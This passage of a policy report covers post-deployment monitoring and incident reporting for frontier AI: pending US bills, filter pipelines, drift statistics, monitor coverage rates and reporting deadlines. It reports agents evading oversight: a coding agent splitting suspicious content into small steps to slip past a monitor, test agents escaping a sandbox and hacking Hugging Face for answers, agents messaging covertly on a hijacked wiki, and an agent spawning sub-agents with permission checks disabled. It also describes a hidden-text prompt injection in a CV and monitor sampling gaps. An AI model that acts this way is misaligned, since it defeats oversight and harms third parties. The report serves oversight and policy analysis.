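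SAFE is also the first of the bills to directly address how fast AI improves. It would let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources the company puts into developing them, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The revised FRONTIER bill is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards.

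| Text | Who watches | Main point of control | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | The company | Publication at release, then incident reports | Seek fines |
| M-25-21 (in force) | The agency that uses the system | The system in use | Stop using it |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed outside bodies | Ongoing assessment, with reports twice a year | Ask a court to act |
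| FRONTIER, July text | Licensed outside bodies | Ongoing assessment, with reports at least twice a year | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release | Refuse approval |
| SAFE draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Tests before release or internal use | Block release; limit the pace of development |

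M-25-21 and the July FRONTIER text clearly cover systems in use. MONITOR and SAFE mainly address whether a company may release or start using a model. SAFE would also require incident reports, and its emergency powers and liability rules could matter after release. SB 53 mostly addresses what a company publishes when it releases a model.

The Great American AI Act draft is less clear about monitoring after deployment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* states that the draft "does not apply post-deployment", but in the context of which state laws would survive. The *Washington Examiner* piece describes verifiers who monitor risk continuously and report at least twice a year. Most likely, the draft left states free to regulate how people use AI after release while still having verifiers monitor developers.

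Two narrower bills would give the government more information about deployed systems. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to report incidents, keep forensic records and be able to shut a system down, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and build their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Tracking this trend across the industry might reveal a danger that nobody would see by watching one product.

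### What the companies have proposed

Anthropic, one of the laboratories that these bills would cover, circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, by The Next Web (October 2026), reported that safety advocates found the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough.

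A month later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed considerably stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His plan mostly covers training and the decision to use a model, with less on monitoring products that customers already have.

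Several of the companies also made voluntary promises in September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check. Because the Accord is voluntary and the companies choose their own auditors, it is closer to self-monitoring than to the licensed verification in FRONTIER.

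### Objections and replies

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The worry is that large companies will help write rules that only they can afford to follow. Anthropic's leaked draft shows that companies try to write the rules. But FRONTIER's heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $5 billion in revenue, so they would burden the leaders more than their smaller competitors. The bill also requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry, and would give Congress a yearly report on whether they are. A bigger danger may be that the companies get weak rules, which would also help them by making it harder to argue for strong ones.

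Another objection is cost. Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the Great American AI Act's auditing regime "aggressive" and objected to its data-sharing requirements. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the later bill as "risk-based", and its tiers fit that description. A verifier with 50 staff who cost $500,000 each would need $25 million a year, which is under 1% of the roughly $3.3 billion a company must spend on AI each year to reach the top tier. Delay could cost far more than fees, especially under MONITOR, where a slow approval would hold up a product.

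The objection about open-weight models is harder to answer. Under FRONTIER, making a model available for others to copy and modify counts as deployment. Once a company has published the weights, it can't see how people use their copies and can't take them back. An emergency order would cover modified versions too. But it would bind only the company, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it probably wouldn't reach a stranger running a copy at home.

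A cautious verifier might therefore demand much more evidence of safety before an open-weight release, and some companies might stop making such releases. The bill doesn't count a model's output as a catastrophic risk if people can find much the same information elsewhere, but developers can't cite another general-purpose AI model as the other source. The thresholds are the main protection for open development, since a university or small company wouldn't need a verifier. For the largest companies, stricter treatment of open-weight releases seems reasonable to the extent that monitoring and recall are what make other releases safe.

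Many critics of the early drafts objected mainly to their override of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed it for the same reason. The July FRONTIER text narrowed the override to frontier transparency, outside verification and incident reporting, but Rep. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The critics have since largely prevailed. Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling", and none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

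SAFE and FRONTIER would also be slow to take effect. Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after enactment, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The July FRONTIER text would hardly be faster. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. If the Under Secretary used all 180 days and issued a licence the next day, the duty to have a verifier would begin about 18 months after enactment. The first report could take another six months. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this timetable look optimistic, since the Under Secretary's post doesn't exist yet and the bill creates it in a single line.

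SAFE's sponsors have a partial answer, because the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Beyer also argues that Congress must act swiftly but get the law right, and has asked experts to comment on the draft. Setting up a competent team of evaluators would take time under any bill. But for the first 18 months, the Secretary would mostly have to rely on the company to find out whether its model was dangerous.

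## How does monitoring work, and what does it miss?

A company that monitors an AI system has to decide which interactions to store, which to check automatically and which to show to a person. A popular system produces far more text than any staff could read, so companies run cheap checks on most of the traffic and save the expensive ones for the small part that looks suspicious. This works fairly well for common failures but much less well for rare ones. Some uses of a model also never reach the company's logs.

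### One CV through the pipeline

Suppose an applicant adds a sentence to his CV telling the model to give him the top score, written in special characters that a language model can read but that don't appear on screen. This weakness exists in real systems, and *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a code change at Microsoft that deletes such characters from users' requests.

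When a recruiter uploads the CV, the software company's servers store the file, the instructions that went with it, the version of the model, the model's answer and the score. The laboratory runs the model, so it has its own copy of the request and the answer, unless it has agreed not to keep them. The bank knows who the applicant is and what the recruiter decided, but nobody has the full record.

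A fast filter checks the text before the recruiter sees a score. It is usually a classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless", and it can block a request immediately. The laboratory's filter checks for dangers such as help with weapons, and would almost certainly let a CV through. To catch the hidden sentence, the software company needs to run its own filter on the copy it holds.

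If that filter flags the CV without blocking it, a larger and slower model can examine the case in more detail. This often happens after the answer has gone out, so the recruiter may already have seen the inflated score. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes providers layering instant filters, slower analysis of flagged interactions and periodic reviews of stored logs.

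A case that still looks suspicious goes to a human reviewer at the software company. She can read the hidden sentence, but she would have to ask the bank whether it invited the applicant to an interview.

The company should also periodically search its stored logs, including interactions that no filter flagged. A sentence hidden in one CV suggests that one applicant is cheating, but if the same sentence appears in 40 CVs, it may have come from a website that sells CV templates. Laboratories also search for patterns, because an attacker can spread a cyberattack over many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days for this reason, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name. Longer storage makes such searches more useful but reduces customers' privacy.

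The last step is correction. The software company can delete the hidden characters and rescore the affected CVs, and the laboratory can make its model harder to fool, but only the bank can reconsider the people it turned down. In the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, engineers fixed just 7.6% by changing code. They improvised a fix for 22.4% and went back to an earlier version for 15.2%, while another 19.7% cleared up without intervention. Quick fixes make sense when a service is down, but they are less adequate for a hiring tool, because getting the tool working properly again doesn't reverse its wrongful rejections.

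### Drift, and answers that come late

Filters look at one interaction at a time, so they are a poor way to find drift. To find it, a company compares this month's inputs with an earlier batch. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, calls the population stability index the dominant tool for this in industry. The company sorts the inputs into categories, works out each category's share of the total in both periods, and adds up the following over all categories:

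(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no share has changed, and every change in a share makes it larger. Suppose the bank starts to attract more applicants from outside finance:

| Applicant's background | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Other finance | 30% | 30% | 0 |
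| Other industries | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, so no alarm goes off. The threshold for a substantial change varies. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives 0.25, while *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical AI, gives 0.2.

The value of 0.06 is below the conventional threshold, but the change in the mix of backgrounds may still be more than chance. Ba points out that the thresholds have no statistical justification, because the risk of a false alarm depends on the number of categories and the size of the samples. A properly calibrated test takes both into account. Chance alone would produce an index this large about one time in five if each set of shares came from 100 applications, but less than once in a million times if each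 came from 1,000.

A low drift value also doesn't show that the tool still works well. Suppose the tool agrees with expert graders on 96% of applicants from banking, 90% from elsewhere in finance and 75% from other industries. Its overall agreement is 90% with the old mix of applicants and 87.9% with the new mix. Wrong decisions have risen by about a fifth, from 10% to 12.1%, without setting off either the drift alarm or the 85% alarm in the software company's monitoring plan.

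The index can even stay at zero while the tool gets much worse. If applicants of every background start writing their CVs with chatbots, the three shares stay the same, but the company can no longer learn much about an applicant from good writing. The relation between the input and the correct answer has changed, and the company can discover this only by checking the tool's scores against correct answers.

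Engineers call the correct answers "ground truth". Rao and colleagues cite research finding that ground truth is often late, expensive or missing after deployment. Suppose the bank receives 200,000 applications a year, and the software company has experts spend three weeks grading a sample every three months. A fault that starts just after one sample could go unnoticed for 16 weeks, by which time the tool would have scored about 60,000 more applicants.

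The bank sees job performance only for the people it hired, so it could also interview a small random sample of applicants the tool ranked low. This would take recruiters some time, but it is one of the few ways to find good applicants whom the tool keeps rejecting.

### A million false alarms

When harms are rare, even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. For example, if people had a billion conversations a day with a model and one in a million were harmful, there would be 1,000 harmful conversations a day. A fast filter that caught 99% of these and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce 990 true alerts and about a million false ones, so only about one alert in a thousand would be real.

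Now add a slower filter that checks everything the fast one flagged. It catches 90% of the harmful conversations it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If the two filters make their mistakes independently, the result is much better:

| | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 990 | About 1,000,000 | 0.1% | About 83,000 hours |
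| Fast filter, then slower filter | 891 | About 10,000 | 8% | About 900 hours |

Reading the remaining alerts would take about 110 people working eight hours a day, compared with more than 10,000 without the slower filter. But the slower filter also increases the number of harmful conversations the company misses from 10 a day to 109.

The assumption that the filters make errors independently matters a lot, because two filters trained on similar examples will probably both flag a novelist writing about a poisoning or a student asking about toxic chemicals. If the slower filter repeated 10% of the fast filter's false alarms instead of 1%, reviewers would have to handle about 100,000 false alarms a day.

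The 99% catch rate is also optimistic, because people who know about a filter will try to get around it. AI agents can do this too. IT Brief UK describes a case from OpenAI's internal monitoring in which a coding agent tried to disguise suspicious content and build it in small steps, so that no single step looked like a problem.

A company could avoid depending on its filters by checking conversations at random. A random sample can turn up harms that nobody thought to build a filter for, but it has to be very large to catch rare ones. If one conversation in a million is harmful, the chance that a sample of n conversations contains no harmful ones is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n, which falls to 5% when n reaches about three million. By the statistical rule of three, the sample size needed for a 95% chance of seeing something at least once is about three divided by how often it happens.

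Three million conversations is only 0.3% of a day's traffic, so a large company could easily select that many, but people would need 250,000 hours to read them. If the company ran the fast filter on the sample first, it could expect about 3,000 false alarms along with three or so harmful conversations.

Sampling works well for common failures. The software company's quarterly check of 300 CVs has a 95% chance of showing a fault that affects one applicant in 100, but only a 26% chance of showing one that affects one in 1,000.

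### How much do developers check?

Anthropic and OpenAI have released some figures on how much they monitor, though these cover use inside the companies and not use by customers. The commentary on Anthropic's report lists how much of the internal traffic its automated monitors read after the fact:

| Internal traffic at Anthropic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with written reasoning, from common agent programs | The model's output | All |
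| Answers with written reasoning that involve tools | The model's output | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | The request and the output | 25% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | The request and the output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | The request and the output | 0.02%, not consistently |

After a further stage removes false alarms, about 50 cases a week reach human reviewers. That is far fewer than the thousands a day in the example above, but internal traffic is also much smaller than the billion conversations a day assumed there.

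Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in August 2026, mainly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, all of those incidents happened in the traffic that the monitor sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a single harmful action has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. If an incident consisted of 200 actions and the monitor sampled each one separately, its chance of reading at least one would be 33%. At the end of August, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents running on its frontier models, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

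OpenAI reports much higher coverage. According to IT Brief UK, less than 0.1% of the traffic from its internal coding agents goes unmonitored, and the monitor reads the whole conversation, including the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

An outsider would want to know both how much of the traffic a monitor reads and what share of dangerous actions it recognises. A monitor that reads 99.9% of the traffic but recognises only half of the dangerous actions will miss about half of them. A company can estimate the share recognised by planting fake attacks and counting how many reach its reviewers, provided that the fakes resemble what a real attacker or a misbehaving model would do.

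The unmonitored traffic is unlikely to be a random sample. OpenAI's gap consists mainly of custom and local setups, and people with unusual setups may well be doing unusual things. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident involving an employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started several others with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, and the company found out because the jobs were missing. It believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this without a record.

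Much less is public about how laboratories monitor their customers. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Six of them, including Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI, explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs. The other five, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, made commitments that were vague or gave no operational detail. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA described a way to trace what happens to outputs downstream. The companies may well do more than their published frameworks describe.

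### When people notice first

The best evidence on how often automatic monitors miss problems comes from Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models for business customers. Chen and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in the company's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024, and an equal number from its other cloud services. To study causes and fixes, they sorted a much smaller set of severe incidents by hand.

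| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among the monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to contain an incident (the company's actual units are secret) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Engineers and customers noticed the problem first in more than a third of the AI incidents, nearly three times the share for other services. One likely reason is that the services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Another is that Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from ones designed for other kinds of software. Such a monitor might raise an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, but a wrong answer that arrives on time doesn't count as a failed call.

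Most of the severe incidents in the study were ordinary service faults, such as slow responses and failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad outputs or faulty content filters. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well monitors detect dangerous uses of a model. Its records contain only problems that somebody noticed, so they can't be used to work out what share of all failures the monitors missed. The data also come from one company and end in early 2024, so monitoring there may have improved a good deal since.

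Still, the finding is a good reason to make it easy for people to complain. If the bank gave applicants someone to contact, an applicant who knows the tool has misread her degree could report the error months before the next batch of expert grades.

Monitors can also break without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that one setting disabled the company's biological weapons filters on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, so the platforms would have seemed safe to anyone who looked only at the number of flags. The fault lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people.

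Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it later used an AI model to review them. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the fault increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

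That is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming. Finding no real misuse in a sample of 30 is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with more than 30 cases among the roughly 380 red-teaming transcripts. Reading all the transcripts would have taken a few days. The company wrote that a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough.

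A company can guard against this kind of fault at little expense by sending a known harmful test message through each platform every day and raising an alarm if the filter fails to flag it. It should also keep its logs separate from its filters, so that one setting can't disable both.

Stored logs help only if somebody looks at them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar points out that an incident in the company's test runs in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

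### Where the logs run out

Better filters won't help with uses of a model that the company never sees. This is clearest with open-weight models, because developers can't see what people do with their copies, and users can remove any filters that came with them. An organization that runs such a model can still monitor its own use. A bank, for example, can log every score from a model on its own servers, and may even see more than it would with a rented model. But nobody can watch a criminal who runs a copy at home.

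Monitoring also misses what happens inside customers' own applications. The laboratory sees the text that the hiring tool sends to its model and the answer that goes back, but not what the tool does with the answer. The request might contain only a CV and an instruction to rate it from 1 to 10, so the laboratory wouldn't know that the software company automatically rejects everyone below 7. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that developers don't know how people use their models unless deployers monitor that use and report it to them. Sidhu and colleagues add that warning signs may be scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and application developers, so no single company can see them all.

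Staff also use AI through personal accounts. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot on her own phone, the bank's logs don't record it. The chatbot's provider has the conversation, but may not know that she works for a bank or that real people's applications depend on the answer. The bank can block chatbots on its own computers, but giving recruiters an approved tool they like using is probably a better remedy.

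Some harms don't show up in any single record because they are small and spread over many people. Suppose the tool shortlists 10% of applicants from one group and 9% of equally good applicants from another. A rejected applicant couldn't detect this from their own rejection. An analyst would need about 13,500 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. An employer with 500 from each would almost certainly miss it, but 27 such employers could find it by pooling their figures. The software company is the obvious candidate to pool them, if its customers agree to send it the totals. Sidhu and colleagues note that detecting some diffuse harms depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

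A model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested or observed. Good behaviour in monitored traffic is therefore weaker evidence of how the model behaves in unmonitored traffic than it would be for ordinary software.

### What monitoring costs

Participants in the NIST workshops repeatedly named cost as a reason why organisations monitor too little. Rao and colleagues give no prices, but they report that large models take a lot of computing to monitor, that long tasks carried out by AI agents can be especially expensive to check, and that human reviewers add to the cost. Developers may also have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model because it is easier to monitor, which some researchers call a "monitorability tax".

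The cost of monitoring depends mostly on how rare the failures are that a company wants to find. An expert who takes ten minutes per CV can grade the software company's 300 CVs in 50 hours, or 200 hours a year for four rounds. Even a small company can afford that. Reviewing the alerts in the billion-conversation example would take about 160 full-time staff, including weekend cover, or $16 million a year if each cost $100,000. A leading laboratory could easily afford this, but the maker of a hiring tool could not.

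Money alone doesn't solve the staffing problem. Workshop participants found it hard to hire qualified experts and train existing employees, and one warned that an organisation without enough expertise could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Another complained that it can take months to get a field study approved or for a new employee to start, while AI products change faster than that.

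Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect" in monitoring, the temptation to look where data are easy to get rather than where the problem is likely to be. For the hiring tool, downtime figures cost almost nothing, while finding out whether the bank keeps turning away good people requires interviews that no recruiter has time for. A software company with a limited budget would do better to help the bank pay for a few of those interviews than to produce more detailed downtime reports.

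## How does monitoring compare with incident reporting?

A company monitors its AI to find problems, and it reports incidents to tell others, usually a regulator, about the problems it has found. A reporting law can therefore work only as well as companies detect failures, because if a company misses one, it has nothing to report and its reporting deadline doesn't start.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment in July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not know about it at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).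 Hugging Face detected the breach and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible.

In the spring, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, in about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered this after both OpenAI's monitoring and the EU's AI Office had missed it. Even a very short reporting deadline would not have alerted the Commission before somebody noticed the posts, but it could have shortened the wait afterwards, because OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything in public.

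### Triggers, deadlines and recipients

Reporting duties for general-purpose AI are new. In July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted them, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The main European and American rules now look like this:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | A "serious incident", which requires actual harm | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases | The national market surveillance authority |
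| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | A serious incident | Without undue delay; the code of practice allows 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires actual harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in urgent cases |
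| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (not passed) | A "critical safety incident", often without any harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, or law enforcement in urgent cases |

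The EU lists four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An AI system may cause these harms directly or indirectly. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about this.

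Suppose the bank's hiring tool rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group, in breach of EU discrimination law. That would be a serious incident, and the software company would have up to 15 days to report it. None of the American laws in the table would cover it. If the company found the same fault before releasing the tool, it would not have to report it in Europe either. Safety engineers call such an event a near miss, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI industry has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

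The European Commission has tried to clarify the definition in draft guidance on Article 73, which it published on 26 September 2025 and opened for comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. At the end of May the Commission still offered only the draft, and it seems not to have published a final version since. The delay does little harm while the high-risk rules are postponed. The laboratories' duty already applies, and the Commission published a separate reporting template for them in November 2025.

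### Stolen weights, with nobody hurt

The definitions differ most over events that are dangerous but haven't yet injured anyone. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a laboratory's most capable released model on 1 March, the laboratory discovers the theft on 10 June, and nobody has been harmed.

| Rule | Must the laboratory report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Almost certainly not | The article covers high-risk systems and requires one of the listed harms |
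| Article 55 and the code of practice | Probably, within 5 days | The code has a deadline for cybersecurity breaches |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, within 72 hours | Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts |

Under the injury requirement in the state laws, a laboratory's duty to report the theft of a model could depend on a fact it has no way to observe. As with an open-weight model, the laboratory can't see what anyone does with the stolen copy. If somebody later uses it to hurt people, the laboratory may never learn that the attack involved its model.

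The length of the reporting deadline matters less than how soon the theft is detected. With 72 hours to report, the laboratory would tell the government on 13 June, 104 days after the theft. With 15 days, it would do so on 25 June, after 116 days. The shorter deadline saves 12 days, while monitoring that caught the theft within a week would save about three months.

Requiring reports only for incidents that caused harm gives companies a clearer rule and spares regulators from reading thousands of reports about harmless events. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty may burden both companies and regulators, particularly if staff have to review each report by hand. But the burden looks manageable. If a regulator received 10,000 reports a year and spent half an hour sorting each one, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff. Thefts of frontier model weights should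 be far rarer than that, and a government would surely want to know about every one.

### When a model escapes from a test

The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify than a theft of weights. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four triggers in that definition require actual harm to people or more than $1 billion of damage. The other applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show materially increased catastrophic risk.

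The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, without trying to hide anything. The test was meant to draw out hacking skills, not deception, so the condition about the test's purpose is arguably met. The hardest condition to satisfy is the increase in catastrophic risk, because the breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

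Arnold and Llerena's strongest objection is that reports are meant to start investigations, but a company would often have to investigate an incident before it could tell whether the law required a report. They would have companies report unexpected events and signs of advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, and would keep the reports light. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, and in some cases combine them anonymously.

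The July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives would partly achieve this. It keeps the deception trigger but also counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. An escape like the one in July would probably qualify. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could still argue that it never lost control of an agent it shut down after ten minutes.

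European law has a different gap. MLex (2026) reports that the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test and attacks real systems. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. An attack that involves only unreleased models seems most likely to fall outside the Act, and laboratories often use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

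Companies can fill some of these gaps voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will disclose unintended behavior by its models, and came with six reports from the previous six months. This is useful, but OpenAI decides what to include and can change its policy at any time.

### What goes into a report

An incident report can arrive on time and still contain little information. Arnold and Llerena write that the existing state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. FRONTIER would require the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, and would let the Under Secretary add requirements. Neither the state laws nor FRONTIER itself would require a company to tell the regulator how hard it was for the model to escape the test environment or whether the company had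 seen similar behaviour before.

Sidhu and colleagues report that the Commission's draft form for high-risk systems is more detailed, with separate fields for when an incident started, when it ended and when somebody detected it. A regulator could use the start and detection dates to calculate how long a problem went unnoticed. Over many reports, this would be a fairly good measure of a company's monitoring. But the form doesn't define these dates precisely. The "end" could be the day the software company fixed its hiring tool or the day the bank reconsidered the last rejected applicant.

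The form also focuses on harm to users, but in the hiring example the users are the bank's recruiters and the people harmed are the applicants. The reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) would fit this case better because it lets the reporter name many kinds of affected group. It also covers how autonomous the system was, whether several AI systems interacted, and whether the AI directly caused the harm or only contributed to it. A company may not know much of this in the first few days, so it makes sense to require a short notice first and a full account later, as the Commission's approach does.

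Regulators can also ask follow-up questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission was assessing the answers, according to a 6 December report, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission could open formal investigations as early as this month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

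### The study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure how often monitoring and reporting are visible when AI systems fail. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn largely from news reports. They kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 after removing cases such as deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. They then used software to look for evidence that companies had done what the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk call for. The software combined keywords from the reports with other data on each incident.

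| Finding | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Internal monitoring detected the incident | 5.0% (24 of 480) |
| No evidence of post-market monitoring of the kind in Article 72 | 77.1% |
| No evidence of a serious incident report, where Article 73 was relevant | 82.9% |
| Somebody recalled, suspended or withdrew the system | 57.5% |

These figures are much weaker evidence against companies than they appear to be, because a keyword search can only find what somebody wrote down. A journalist who interviews a rejected applicant has little reason to mention that the software company checks 300 CVs every quarter, so the study could easily find no evidence of monitoring that does take place. Mumtaz and colleagues also leave it to future research to compare the software's judgements with those of experts, so its error rate is unknown.

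Most of the incidents also happened before Article 72 even formally applied. The study calls the 77.1% "non-compliant", but almost none of these companies had a duty to comply with Article 72.

Another problem with the 5% figure is that faults a company finds and fixes quietly usually don't end up in a public database. Suppose AI systems fail 1,000 times, and companies' own monitors catch 800 of the failures. If 10 of those 800 become public, along with 190 of the 200 that the monitors missed, a database would show that monitors caught 5% of incidents, when they had caught 80%. In Microsoft's internal records, which don't depend on publicity, automatic monitors reported most of the incidents, though these were largely ordinary service faults.

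In the study, 87.5% of the internally detected incidents showed full or partial compliance with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may directly improve compliance. They acknowledge that they had only 24 internally detected incidents and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general.

A more basic problem is that the comparison is partly circular. The study judged compliance with Article 72 partly by how the incident was detected. A fault found by a company's own monitoring counted as evidence that the company had monitoring, so the internally detected group was bound to score well. The gap was much smaller for the NIST framework, at 95.8% against 58.1%, and that measure depends more on what companies did after an incident, such as withdrawing the system. This suggests that the circular definition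 produced much of the Article 72 gap.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that outsiders find most of the AI failures the public hears about. Laws that let only companies file reports would exclude these outsiders. FRONTIER would let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, but the Under Secretary would not have to review those reports, only the ones from developers.

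### What a count of incidents can show

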